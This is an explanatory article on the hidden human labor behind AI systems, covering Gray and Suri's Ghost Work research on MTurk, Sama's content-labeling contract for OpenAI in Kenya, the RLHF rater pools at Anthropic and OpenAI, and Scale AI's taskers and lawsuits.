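# Siddharth Suri's Ghost Work and the data labor behind generative AI

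## What Gray and Suri found in 2019

Ghost work is paid human labor that users of a website, an app or an artificial intelligence (AI) system think is done by software. The name comes from Gray and Suri's *Ghost Work* (2019), a study of people who tag pictures, check search results and review flagged posts for technology companies, often from home and for very small sums per task. Mary L. Gray is an anthropologist. Siddharth Suri is a computational social scientist who studies social behavior with large datasets and online experiments. Both worked at Microsoft Research when the book came out, and its website lists Suri as a senior principal researcher. Since 2022, journalists, scholars and unions have also applied the term to the people who train and filter large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Whether the term fits these workers depends on what Gray and Suri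 meant by it and how good their evidence was.

### What makes a job ghost work

Gray and Suri start from on-demand work in general. A company breaks a job into tasks, and a program hands them out over the internet through an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of commands that one piece of software uses to call on another. In on-demand work, a person does each task. The worker claims a task when it appears and earns a fee for it, but has no ordinary employer and so no salary, sick leave or settled legal status. Gray and Suri call on-demand work "neither inherently good nor bad". It becomes ghost work when the customer cannot see that a person is involved. Gray similarly told MIT Technology Review that the label applies once the seller pitches the service as having no humans in the loop. To meet their full definition, work must be on demand, sourced online, invisible to the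 user and done without an ordinary employer.

The book's clearest illustration is a partly invented story about an Uber driver who shaves off his beard. His morning selfie no longer matches the photo on file, so Uber's software flags his account. A woman in Hyderabad, working through a platform called CrowdFlower, compares the two pictures under a time limit and clicks "okay". The passenger gets into the car without knowing about the check. Gray and Suri made up the names and admit that they never watched such a check, but they estimate that it happens in one of every 100 Uber pickups in the United States, or about 13,000 times a day.

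A reviewer for Jotwell, an online law journal, noticed that Gray and Suri sometimes stretch the term "ghost work" to cover all sorts of platform workers, although it mainly refers to the unseen people who supply human judgment to AI systems. Some ghost workers also have something closer to an employer than it first appears. Kala, a mother of two in Bangalore with a degree in electrical engineering, does tasks on a Microsoft platform, but she gets them through an outsourcing company that supplies the platform's staff. That arrangement already partly resembles a managed vendor, a company that employs and supervises annotators and sells their work to AI developers, as Sama later did in Kenya.

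### Five years, two countries, four platforms

The research began in 2013 and ran for five years in the United States and India, which had the largest pools of on-demand labor. Gray and Suri studied four task platforms and report more than 200 interviews, tens of thousands of survey responses and dozens of behavioral experiments. *The Crowd is a Collaborative Network* (2016), by Gray, Suri and colleagues, reports 1,364 completed surveys across both countries and 118 interviews in India from the first stretch of the project.

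| Platform | Who ran it | Typical work | Survey respondents | Interviews in India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) | Amazon | An open market of small tasks such as image tagging and surveys | 451 | 62 |
| Universal Human Relevance System (UHRS) | Microsoft, for its own use | Similar small tasks, such as judging search results | 684 | 33 |
| LeadGenius | A start-up with social aims | Finding business contacts for corporate clients | 188 | 21 |
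| Amara | A nonprofit | Captions and translations for video | 168 | 2 |

(The survey column adds up to more than 1,364 because some people worked on several platforms.)

A survey posted on MTurk attracts people who like doing surveys, so the researchers also placed theirs inside other jobs. After a worker had classified ten emails, for instance, a link offered the survey for a bonus. They could not do this on UHRS, where vendors managed the workforce. In India they spent an average of 40 hours a week with a core group of 40 workers, in homes, cafés, mosques and cricket grounds. The sample still favors English speakers, because the surveys were in English, and people who already knew others in the trade, because some interviewees came through other workers or online forums. Gray and Suri were also Microsoft employees studying a Microsoft labor system. Their position presumably helped them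 see inside it, but it also gave them a stake in the findings.

### The last mile keeps moving

Gray and Suri's central claim is that the desire to eliminate human labor always generates new tasks for humans, which they call the paradox of automation's last mile. The "last mile" is the gap that remains wherever software still falls short of human ability. Engineers hire people to cover the gap and use their answers to train the software, which then takes over the task. By then the engineers want the software to do something harder, so they need people again. Gray and Suri's main recent example is social media, which created the need to review billions of posts. Automatic filters could not reliably tell hate speech from sarcasm, so the work still required people.

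People step in when software produces an uncertain result, as in the Uber example, and they also label the examples it learns from beforehand. A search engine can find pictures of camelback couches because people have already labeled a few hundred images "camelback couch". A classification algorithm checks whether the shapes in a new picture resemble those in the labeled images more than those in other images. Adding such labels to data so that a model can learn from them is called data annotation, or labeling.

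This evidence is weak support for the word "always." Gray and Suri's argument does have historical precedent. In the late 1800s, the textile mills of Lowell, Massachusetts, paid farm families to finish by hand the shirt pieces that were too delicate for the machines. But a series of such cases cannot establish that each round of automation creates as much work as it removes, or work that pays as well. Gray and Suri themselves describe the resulting labor markets as temporary. The safer conclusion is that the AI systems of 2019 depended on this labor, and that its disappearance from one task was poor evidence that it would soon disappear altogether.

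### Who pays for finding the work

An ordinary employer spends money on recruiting, training and keeping staff. Platforms appear to have done away with those costs. In the companion to the book, Gray and Suri's *Ghost Work Reader's Guide* (2019), the authors argue that the costs have moved to the workers. Joan, who lives in Houston with her elderly mother, has to keep refreshing a web page to catch tasks before someone else does. After years of practice she makes about $40 in an average ten-hour day, or $4 an hour. Justin, a stay-at-home father who labeled furniture, had no idea what a camelback couch was and spent a long time on Google finding out, without pay. And the fee itself may never arrive: in a national survey that the authors ran with the Pew Research Center in 2016, 30 percent of gig workers said that this had happened to them at least once. (Gig workers are a broader group than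 ghost workers, so the figure is only a rough guide.)

Workers in India sometimes faced more unusual overhead. Gray and colleagues met Joseph, a student in Kerala whose application for an MTurk account failed because his identity papers showed an old address. He worked on another man's account and gave the man 20 percent of the earnings. Fareed, in Hyderabad, belonged to a circle of friends who alerted each other to good tasks by ringing and hanging up before the call connected, which cost nothing.

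People put up with this to very different degrees. Gray and Suri divide workers into "experimentalists", who try a task or two and leave, "regulars", who work routinely, and "always-on" workers, who do 80 percent of the tasks. Similarly, at Amara, 10 to 20 percent of the people did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Platform designers treated workers as interchangeable, but in practice requesters (the people and companies that post and pay for tasks) relied on a small, experienced core. According to Gray and Suri, the most successful workers could all rely on one another.

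In *The Communication Network Within the Crowd* (Yin, Gray and colleagues, 2016), Suri and three co-authors set out to map every link between MTurk workers, which the platform does not record. They posted a task that paid $1 and took about ten minutes. Each worker chose a nickname, answered questions about themselves and swapped nicknames with any other workers they knew. They then saw a live picture of the whole network and could add a link to another worker only by typing that worker's nickname. The researchers paid nothing per link, so workers had no money to gain by inventing them.

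In August and September 2015, 10,354 workers completed the task, which Yin and colleagues consider close to a census of active workers at the time. Of these, 1,389 people, or 13.4 percent, had at least one link, and they shared 5,268 links in total. The median connected worker had two links, and one had 321. Eighty-six percent of the links ran only through online forums, which workers had built for themselves.

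Connected workers did somewhat better. On average, requesters had approved 98.6 percent of their past work, compared with 97.4 percent for other workers. The gap is small, but it matters because many requesters admit only workers with high approval rates. Connected workers also tended to find the researchers' task sooner. These are correlations, so contacts may help people succeed, or people who stay and succeed may gain more contacts.

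The result supports the book, though less fully than the interviews suggest. Some workers did form a network, and they were more experienced than average, but nearly 87 percent of workers reported no link to anyone. Some of these surely had contacts with whom they never swapped nicknames, and 55.5 percent of the unconnected used forums, where they could pick up tips without knowing anybody. For most people on MTurk, collaboration probably meant reading strangers' posts.

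### How much power requesters had

On MTurk a requester sets the price, judges the finished work and can refuse to pay for it. A refusal also lowers the worker's approval rate, which can shut them out of other tasks. Gray and Suri add that 10 percent of requesters posted 98 to 99 percent of all tasks, and that only 4 percent of MTurk workers earned more than $7.25 an hour, the federal minimum wage. These figures are consistent with requesters having the power to hold down pay, but they don't prove it, since low pay can have other causes.

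A more direct test is to see what happens when pay changes. If workers can easily go elsewhere, a requester who offers slightly less should lose most of them. If few leave, the requester has the power to hold pay down, which economists call monopsony. The usual measure is the elasticity of labor supply, the percentage change in the number of workers who accept when pay changes by one percent. *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (Dube, Jacobs and colleagues, 2018), which Suri wrote with three other researchers, estimates this elasticity in two ways.

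They first collected records of about 645,000 batches of MTurk tasks posted between 2014 and 2017 and looked at whether better-paid batches filled faster. A raw comparison can't show this, because dull or difficult tasks may pay more and still fill slowly. So they trained one machine-learning model to predict each batch's pay from its description and other features, and another to predict how long it would take to fill. They then checked whether batches that paid more than predicted also filled faster than predicted. Batches that paid 10 percent more than predicted filled only about 0.8 percent faster, an elasticity of roughly 0.08.

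This approach still fails if some unrecorded feature of a task affects both its pay and its appeal. Experiments avoid the problem by setting pay at random, and Dube and colleagues reanalyzed five of them. Two offered extra work to people who had already finished a task. The other three first asked workers whether they wanted to hear about future jobs, then split those who said yes into groups and offered each group the new job at a single rate of pay. In one of these, 357 of 600 people accepted a review-sorting task at 3 cents and 371 of 600 accepted it at 5 cents, a difference of about two percentage points for two thirds more pay. In another, 68 of 131 people agreed to brainstorm uses for a brick without pay.

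The average across the five experiments, weighted by precision, was 0.14. This means that a 10 percent increase in pay attracts 1.4 percent more workers, as co-author Suresh Naidu explained in *Online labor markets may look competitive. They aren't* (Good Authority, 2018). The published version by Dube and colleagues (2020) gives the overall result as "around 0.1".

What would a buyer do with that much power? Suppose a finished task is worth p to the requester, the pay is w, and the number of workers who accept grows in proportion to w raised to the power e, where e is the elasticity. Profit is then proportional to (p − w) × w^e. It is highest where (p − w)/w = 1/e, the condition that Dube and colleagues use in the *Appendix for Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (2018) for requesters in a hurry. Rearranged, it gives:

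w = p × e/(1 + e)

With e = 0.1, pay is 0.1/1.1 of the task's value, or about 9 percent, so a task worth a dollar to the requester would pay 9 cents. The requester can cut pay that far because, at this elasticity, going from a dollar to 9 cents drives away only about a fifth of the workers. With e = 10, pay would be 91 percent of the task's value.

The 9 percent is an estimate from the model, since the researchers did not observe what a task was worth to the person who posted it. It assumes that requesters push pay as low as is profitable, and that workers would respond to enormous pay cuts as they did to the much smaller differences in most of the data. The 2018 paper used a fuller version of the model, which separated the pay that attracts workers from the pay that keeps them, and estimated that workers receive less than 20 percent of their productivity. Both estimates assume that requesters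 use all their power over pay, so they are less certain than the finding of low elasticity.

The cause of this market power is less certain. The concentration of requesters, which the book discusses, may not be the main cause; Naidu called it a weak measure of market power on its own. He also pointed to workers' strong preferences among tasks and to a crude search page that did not let them sort tasks by actual hourly pay. A platform could fix the search page fairly easily. The estimates are also specific to MTurk, and a vendor that hires staff for an hourly wage might face quite different workers.

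### What the book proposed

Gray and Suri do not propose abolishing on-demand work. Many of the people they met valued it: between 29 and 54 percent, depending on the platform, gave self-improvement or control over their own time as their main motive rather than money. The proposals in the Gray and Suri guide mostly try to give this workforce what a job used to provide:

- a social safety net that does not depend on the hours or place of work
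- credentials and reputations that workers control and can take from one platform to another
- training, and pay that rewards people for being available at short notice
- penalties for employers who misclassify workers, pay them late or do not pay them
- tools that let workers collaborate, in place of designs that keep them apart

In her interview with MIT Technology Review, Gray listed health care, paid time off, co-working spaces and continuing education as parts of the safety net. LeadGenius was evidence that a platform could voluntarily give workers some support. It set a minimum wage, arranged mentoring and raised hourly pay by 8 percent for workers who completed a 90-day trial and remained punctual. But LeadGenius and Amara sold fairly skilled services to clients who cared about quality. The monopsony result suggests why a platform for cheap, simple tasks might not follow them. If low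 pay drives hardly anyone away, a requester loses money by raising it.

### From labeling to ranking

Most of the AI labor in the book consists of sorting things into categories. Chatbots need some of that too, but they also brought in a different task. A large language model first learns to predict text from a huge body of human writing, and if its developers stopped there it would reproduce the abuse and prejudice in that writing along with everything else. The main remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's comparisons of its answers. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks it into four steps:

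1. People rank several answers that the model has produced, using some criterion such as helpfulness or harmlessness.
2. If more than one person has ranked the same answers, the developers combine the rankings, for instance by majority vote.
3. The developers use the rankings to build a second model, the reward model, which can score any answer, including ones that nobody has ranked.
4. They adjust the language model's parameters so that answers with high scores become more likely.

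Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model on the comparisons directly.

A filter for harmful text works more like the couch example. The labeler reads one passage at a time and marks whether it contains, say, hate speech or sexual abuse. A classifier learns from the marked passages to recognize others like them. Developers can then use it to remove such text from the training data, or to block it in the chatbot's input or output. Blocking text this way doesn't change the language model itself.

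A ranking, by contrast, is relative. Two answers about a tax return may both be good or both be wrong, but the rater, the person paid to compare them, records only which is better. That preference then affects how the chatbot answers other people's questions, including many unrelated to tax. The two tasks also expose workers to different material. A rater may go a whole day without reading anything upsetting, unless the job is to test a model for harmful answers. A classifier learns to recognize abuse from examples of it, so somebody has to read them. Workers at Sama in Kenya did this for OpenAI's filter, while companies such as Scale AI recruited people to rank and write answers.

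## Kenyan workers at Sama and the OpenAI contract

Sama is a San Francisco company that hired people in Kenya, Uganda and India to label data for technology firms. Leila Janah founded it in 2008 as a nonprofit that would "give work" to the poor, and it later became a for-profit company. Its best-known job, a small one for OpenAI, began a year before ChatGPT came out. Most of the public evidence about that job comes from *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME investigation based on hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and anonymous interviews with four of the workers.

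### What OpenAI bought

GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT, wrote fluently but was prone to violent, sexist and racist remarks. To build a detector for such text, OpenAI began sending Sama passages to label in November 2021, eventually tens of thousands of them. Some graphically described child sexual abuse, murder, torture and suicide. OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama worth about $200,000 in total. Sama split around three dozen workers into three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence.

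These workers' labels trained a separate detector, which OpenAI confirmed it later built into ChatGPT. OpenAI also said that the work helped it remove toxic text from training data. The workers did not do RLHF, since they never ranked a chatbot's answers, so the common claim that they "trained ChatGPT" is only loosely true.

The labeling still took judgment. In March 2022 one worker was reading an explicit story in which a character's consent was ambiguous, and she asked OpenAI's researchers whether to mark it as sexual violence. The document that records her question contains no reply.

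### Quotas, pay and the contract rate

Three workers told Perrigo that they had to label between 150 and 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. A passage could be 100 words long or well over 1,000. Sama said the quota was 70. A worker labeling 250 passages would have about two minutes for each, compared with almost eight at Sama's figure.

Most of the workers were junior labelers, whom Sama called agents. They earned a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings ($170) a month, a bonus of about $70 for handling explicit material, and commission for speed and accuracy. Quality analysts, who checked the agents' labels, earned more. For comparison, the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour at the time.

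OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 for each hour of work. Dividing take-home pay by that rate gives the workers' share:

| Worker | Take-home pay per hour | Share of the $12.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, lowest pay | $1.32 | 10.6% |
| Agent who beat every target | $1.44 | 11.5% |
| Quality analyst who met every target | $2.00 | 16.0% |
| Lowest pay according to Sama | $1.46 | 11.7% |
| Highest pay according to Sama | $3.74 | 29.9% |

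Sama would not say which jobs paid near the top of its range. It did say that the $12.50 covered all its costs, including infrastructure, benefits, and the salaries of quality analysts and team leaders. This is a fair objection to treating the other 89 percent as profit. The pay figures are also after tax, so an agent cost Sama more than $1.32 an hour. But even on Sama's own numbers, its lowest-paid workers on the project took home less than an eighth of what OpenAI paid for their time. (The resemblance to the 9 percent in the monopsony model is a coincidence, since nobody knows what the detector was worth to OpenAI.)

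OpenAI replied that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. It said it had understood that workers could get one-to-one counseling and refuse any task without penalty, and that Sama would limit their exposure to explicit material. So OpenAI chose the material and agreed on a price, while Sama set the workers' reading speed and pay, which meant each company could blame the other for the working conditions.

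### The harm, and why the work stopped

All four workers said the job had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions of a scene of sexual abuse he had read. They were entitled to counseling, but all four said the sessions didn't help and were rare because of pressure to be productive. Sama responded that licensed therapists were available at any time, individually or in groups. Richard Mathenge, who led one of the teams, gave a similar account in *The Humans in the Machine*, a Mozilla podcast episode about data workers. He said he had asked for psychiatric help for his team once the texts turned explicit, and that some members were later too traumatized to find work. These accounts come from a few people who chose to speak, so they can't show how common the harm was. But they agree with one another, and reading such passages all day probably harmed some workers.

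The contracts ended eight months early. In February 2022 Sama had started a separate pilot for OpenAI, collecting sexual and violent images. It delivered 1,400 of them for $787.50, and a billing document classed some as child sexual abuse. Sama said that OpenAI had added illegal categories after the work began, and that Sama then canceled all its work for the company. OpenAI said it had never wanted such images, blamed a miscommunication, and said it had not opened them.

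Managers gave workers another reason, TIME's February 14 exposé of Sama's other sensitive business, moderating posts for Facebook. Three days after it was published, Sama's chief executive told senior colleagues that the OpenAI work would wind down. Both reasons may well have played a part.

Not all of the workers welcomed the news. One recalled telling managers that the job was "a way to provide for our families". Sama moved most of the workers to lower-paid work without the $70 bonus, and the others lost their jobs.

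### Impact sourcing and the local alternative

The main defense of companies like Sama is that their jobs are better than whatever else is available. Sama made this its business model under the name impact sourcing, meaning outsourcing that hires disadvantaged people and is presented as a way out of poverty. Good evidence supports part of this claim. Muldoon, Cant and colleagues (2023), in *The poverty of ethical AI*, cite a randomized trial that researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran from 2017 to 2020. People who received training and a job at Sama earned 40 percent more on average over the three years than people who did not. Sama also reported that 70 percent of its impact-sourcing hires in Nairobi had lived on less than $1.90 a day.

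In April and May 2023, Muldoon and colleagues visited two Sama offices in Nairobi and one in Gulu, Uganda, where they watched people work and conducted 46 interviews with workers and managers. Sama had invited the researchers and arranged most of the interviews, which would likely tilt the sample in its favor. To check for this, they also interviewed current and former workers they had found independently and never named to the company. The OpenAI project had ended by then and most of the work was labeling images, so the study describes Sama as an employer rather than the conditions on that contract.

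Sama said that it paid a living wage, which its own staff calculated as 27,469 shillings ($201) a month in Kenya for 2022. One Kenyan worker's payslip showed a base salary of 23,805 shillings, another worker said newcomers started on 20,000, and a third worker earned 28,000. A senior manager said that everyone earned at least the living wage, including bonuses and benefits.

Job security was worse. Managers described yearly contracts, but most workers the researchers met had contracts of one or three months, and a few had contracts as short as a week. When a project shrank, Sama put people "on the bench", where they waited without pay, sometimes for months, until another project needed them. Managers estimated that about 1,000 people might be on the bench at any time, with 2,000 more trained and ready and 40,000 applications on file. Workers had ten-hour days, including breaks, while software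 logged when they were idle, and some stayed late without pay to meet their targets. Some women said that managers demanded sex in return for jobs, or benched pregnant workers to avoid paying for parental leave.

Researchers from Fairwork, a project that scores employers out of ten on pay, contracts, management and similar standards, gave Sama zero in August 2023. Sama responded, and by December it had raised base pay to the living wage, made 12-month contracts standard and stopped using screen-monitoring software, among other changes. Fairwork raised its score to five. Some of the workers confirmed the changes in follow-up conversations.

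The 40 percent is open to challenge as a defense. In *Data Work and its Layers of (In)visibility*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Williams and Miceli (2023) call it a myth that $2 an hour is fair pay in a country like Kenya. They argue that such wages barely cover survival and leave nothing for planning a future or educating children, and that pay should depend on the nature and value of the work, not on where the worker lives. Someone who thinks fairness is relative to local prices will reject that last premise, but will find the living-wage evidence harder to dismiss, because the benchmark is itself local and some of Sama's base salaries fell below it.

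The trial shows that people earned more with a Sama job than without one, and workers in the Muldoon study often said the same. That is important, but the critics' concerns are broader. The trial cannot show that $1.32 was a reasonable share of $12.50, and higher earnings do not cancel out the harm from reading descriptions of child abuse.

Muldoon and colleagues think competition leaves vendors little room to raise pay, since clients can move a contract across the world over a small difference in price. But Safiya Husain, a co-founder of the Indian data company Karya, told Mozilla that Karya pays at least 400 rupees (about $5) an hour and can still make a profit of 30 to 40 percent. Her figures suggest that some vendors can avoid very low pay, although they are the company's own, and Karya's recordings of Indian languages may face less competition than ordinary labeling.

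### From camera glasses to liquidation

In January 2023 Sama announced that it would stop all content moderation and text work to concentrate on images and video. It let a $3.9 million moderation contract with Facebook lapse, which eliminated about 200 jobs, but kept labeling data for Facebook's parent company, Meta.

In February 2026 the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet reported that Sama's annotators were viewing uncensored footage from Meta's camera glasses, some of it intimate or violent. In *How AI’s Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, a night-shift worker under the pseudonym Grace told Arends (2026) that Meta emptied the queues of work around midnight on the day of the story, and that a search for the leakers began.

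On April 16 Sama announced 1,108 redundancies because Meta was ending the contract. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that Sama tried and failed to keep the work. Grace said staff were told the exposé was the cause. The website AI Directory reports Meta's explanation that Sama did not meet its standards. The timing makes the workers' version plausible but doesn't prove it.

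Grace had been at Sama for more than a decade and earned 30,000 shillings (about $230) a month before tax. That is only 9 percent above the living wage Sama had calculated for 2022, after four years of rising prices.

TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* reported that Sama promised counseling and said it would continue annotation and model evaluation. On November 9 of the same year, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reported, based on a letter to Sama's creditors, that the company was winding down and selling its assets.

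The best-documented of those lawsuits come from Facebook moderators, not the OpenAI team. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued in May 2022 over working conditions. *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (Otieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) recounts that another 43 moderators went to court in March 2023, arguing that Meta was also responsible because it benefited from their work and controlled parts of it. In *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, Muthoni reports a suit by 30 people for 3.6 billion shillings, roughly $28 million.

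The status of the cases is less clear. According to a headline in Distill Intelligence's *Latest Sama News & Updates*, Kenya's labor court ruled for 187 former moderators against Meta and Sama. Such a ruling may concern only a preliminary point, such as whether the court can hear the case, so the headline alone does not show that the moderators won damages. In mid-November 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) still described an ongoing dispute over who is accountable. Sama's liquidation presumably makes Meta's share of the liability more important, since Sama may have little left to pay claims.

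Workers have also organized outside the courts. On May 1, 2023, 150 moderators in Nairobi, some of whom had worked on the ChatGPT project, voted to register a union. Koebler reports in *‘A.I. Is African Intelligence’* that a newer group, the Data Labelers Association, had 870 members by January 2026. The association campaigns for better pay, mental health care and an end to the nondisclosure agreements that keep workers from describing their jobs.

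### An employer, an office and shifts

Gray and Suri's definition fits the OpenAI contract well in one respect, because the labor was hidden from almost everyone who used the result. OpenAI does not name its outsourcing companies, and Mathenge realized only later that his project was for ChatGPT. OpenAI seems to have been just as remote from the workers, given the unanswered question about consent.

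But the definition also rules out ordinary employment, and Sama's workers had an employer, payslips, supervisors and a desk in Nairobi. Many commuted for an hour or two each way. The differences between this managed vendor and a task platform such as MTurk affect who bears which risks:

| | Task platform (MTurk) | Managed vendor (Sama before its 2023 reforms) |
|---|---|---|
| How work arrives | The worker finds and claims each task | A manager assigns the worker to a project |
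| Basis of pay | A fee per task, which the requester can refuse | A monthly salary plus bonuses |
| When work runs out | Unpaid searching | Unpaid time on the bench |
| Who supervises | Largely software and the requester's ratings | Team leaders, quality analysts and tracking software |

The row on idle time shows that the contrast is less sharp than it looks. Like Joan refreshing her web page in Houston, a benched worker in Nairobi lost income when there was no work. Sama also used labor on demand, though by the project rather than by the task. A senior Sama employee told Muldoon and colleagues that the company had advertised itself as an alternative to the gig economy but was "essentially just contracting people".

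For an ethnography of two annotation centers in India, Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues (2023) spent 160 hours observing teams in the summer of 2022. One team of nearly 100 people supported a cashierless checkout system for shops, mostly in richer countries. Shoppers picked up what they wanted and left, and the software billed them. When the software failed to identify a shopper or an item, an annotator corrected the bill in near real time.

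The annotators worked in an office with fixed shifts, team leaders and six days off a month, although to a shopper this is ghost work in its purest form, much like the Uber selfie check. Each week the client dictated how many people it needed on every shift, with the most at night, when North American shops were busy. In one sample week the night shift went from 33 people on Wednesday to 43 on Sunday. Demand still varied as it does on an on-demand platform, but managers handled the changes through a roster, so a worker might lose a weekend rather than a day's pay.

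Some authors, including Williams and Miceli, apply "ghost work" both to platforms like MTurk and to "specialized companies like Sama." Williams and Miceli define it as the undervalued human labor behind automated websites and apps. Their definition is broader than Gray and Suri's because it drops the condition about employers. Gray and Suri's book gives the broader definition some support, since Kala got her Microsoft tasks through an outsourcing company. The broader definition is also useful because it includes vendors, which are a growing part of the industry. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues and Muldoon and colleagues both report that AI developers have been moving annotation from open platforms to vendors in search of better quality.

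The broad version hides a difference that matters in law. Kenyan redundancy rules applied to Sama's layoffs because Sama was an employer there, and moderators had a company in Nairobi to sue. It is harder for them to hold the client responsible. Grace told Arends that she worked on Meta's software and that Meta's system tracked her productivity and bathroom breaks, yet Meta maintained that Sama was the employer. Muldoon and colleagues therefore want rules that bind the client, and point to a 2023 German law that requires companies to check their suppliers for human rights violations, with fines of up to 8 million euros.

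## Raters and taskers who train chatbots

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, got most of the human rankings for an early assistant from workers on MTurk, one of the four platforms Gray and Suri studied. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) is still one of the fullest accounts of who did this ranking for a major AI developer.

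### Anthropic's workers on MTurk

Each worker chatted with a model about any subject they liked. After each message, they saw two possible replies and picked the more helpful and honest one before continuing. In another version of the task, workers tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful and picked the worse reply. Together, the workers produced about 160,000 comparisons.

Anthropic invited American workers who held MTurk's "Masters" qualification. Its researchers then reviewed the most prolific, roughly 20 people who had produced about 80 percent of the data, and kept those whose conversations were varied and sophisticated. They did not screen workers on the quality of their choices, because they guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well. That guess looks doubtful, because the researchers' own choices later matched the workers' only about 63 percent of the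 time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Some of the disagreement may have been a matter of taste.

The regular group eventually had about 30 people, half from MTurk and half from Upwork, a site for hiring freelancers. Of the 28 who answered a demographic survey, 20 had a degree and 23 were between 25 and 44. A larger group of MTurk workers got tasks less regularly, and their job was mostly to provoke harmful replies. So the people with less steady work did much of the unpleasant work. However, Anthropic warned them about upsetting content and often invited them to switch to the other version of the task.

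Bai and colleagues tried to pay everyone well above California's minimum wage, and they raised the fee per task when a slow model held workers up. This is the employer's own account, and it includes no hourly figures.

Much of this matches the book. A small core group, like Gray and Suri's "always-on" workers, did most of the work. But Anthropic's core group also had a Slack channel, where researchers announced tasks and discussed difficult cases every day. This made the workers quite visible to the requester, though Claude's eventual users still couldn't see them.

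OpenAI used a similar number of people for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reports that the company hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, only 17 percent of them from the United States. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI compared candidates' rankings with those of its own researchers before hiring them.

### A job on Remotasks

Scale AI, a San Francisco company founded in 2016, sells labeled data to AI developers and the US military. Its labelers work through websites with other names, first Remotasks and later also Outlier. Scale falls between a task platform and a managed vendor. Anyone can sign up, but they have to pass courses and exams before they can work, and Scale monitors their performance.

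*AI Is a Lot of Work* (Dzieza, 2023) is the most detailed independent description of the job. Josh Dzieza, a journalist at The Verge, interviewed more than two dozen annotators around the world and signed up for Remotasks himself. To apply, he only had to give contact details and some facts about his computer and internet connection. In Nairobi, Remotasks also recruited through boot camps, which took in 50 people every two weeks and then sent the graduates home to work alone.

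Before he could do a paid task, Dzieza had to complete an unpaid course called "GFD Chunking", which turned out to mean labeling clothes in social-media photos. The rules were hard to guess. A photograph of a dress in a magazine counted as clothing, and so did a shirt's reflection in a mirror, but armor and flippers did not. After much trial and error he reached the paid work, where the instructions had grown to 43 pages. Engineers had kept adding rules because a model learns badly if some annotators label reflected shirts and others ignore them.

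Victor, who had joined as a university student in Nairobi, knew the rules well enough but had difficulty finding work. Projects appeared without warning, often late at night, and lasted from a few hours to several weeks. He began waking about every three hours to check his queue, and he once stayed up for 36 hours marking elbows, knees and heads in pictures of crowds. He and other taskers warned each other about bad tasks over WhatsApp, as MTurk workers did on their forums. When he had worked out a new task, he taught it to others in video calls.

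Most tasks paid a fixed fee, from a few cents to several dollars. Kenyan annotators told Dzieza that this came to about $5 to $10 an hour when Remotasks first arrived, but only $1 to $3 by early 2023. Annotators in the United States generally earned $10 to $25. Scale said that its economists considered skills, the local cost of living and other factors to make pay fair and competitive. Former employees said pay worked more like surge pricing, changing with how many annotators were available and how quickly the client needed the data. If so, pay in Kenya may have fallen partly because the boot camps had trained so many people.

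Some Kenyan taskers responded by pretending to be elsewhere. They rented proxy servers and bought fake identity papers, and Victor earned double the Kenyan rate by appearing to work from Malaysia. This is an interesting contrast with the MTurk experiments, in which better pay attracted hardly anyone extra. These taskers went after higher pay once they knew where it was, even though Scale was suspending accounts for it. (Dzieza lost his own account, with earnings of about $1.50, probably because he had used similar software for his reporting.)

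Victor did not know that he was working for Scale until Dzieza told him. Neither company's website mentioned the other, and Scale said this was because its clients demanded confidentiality. The instructions for one of Victor's tasks closely resembled OpenAI's, so he was probably helping to train ChatGPT for about $3 an hour.

Anna, in Texas, did work much more like that of Anthropic's workers. Remotasks put her in a Slack channel with 1,500 others, and she spent her days talking to a chatbot, picking the better of two replies and explaining her choice. When both were bad, she wrote a better one about half the time. The chatbot said it was Sparrow, built by Google DeepMind, which was more than Remotasks told her about the client. Anna earned about $14 an hour plus bonuses, and enjoyed the work more than the $10-an-hour job she could have had at a local discount store. People in the industry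 told Dzieza that comparisons like hers sold for about $1 each.

### Scale AI in court

In June 2025 Meta invested roughly $14 billion in Scale for a 49 percent stake. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was phasing out its work with Scale after the deal, although Reuters still listed OpenAI among Outlier's clients in October 2026.

By then Scale was already facing lawsuits over whether its taskers were really independent contractors. Steve McKinney, a former worker, sued in December 2024. He alleged that the company promised $25 to $40 an hour, then reduced or refused pay when projects ran over their time limits, according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025). King & Siegel, a law firm that represents employees in wage disputes, writes in *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million* that he also accused Scale of periodically screenshotting workers' computers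 and moving people to lower-paid projects without notice.

California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company can prove three things: that it does not control the work, that the work is outside its usual business, and that the worker runs an independent business of the same kind. The second would be especially hard for Scale to prove, since it sells labeled data. Scale denied liability but agreed to pay $12.5 million to people who had worked for it while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. A San Francisco court preliminarily approved the settlement. Because the parties settled before trial, the court did not decide whether taskers are employees.

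In a separate suit, Outlier workers said Scale had assigned them to write disturbing prompts about violence and abuse without adequate psychological protection. Chloe Agape, who had worked for Scale from New York, sued for unpaid wages on May 9, 2025. Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit* notes that the US Department of Labor dropped its investigation of the company the same day.

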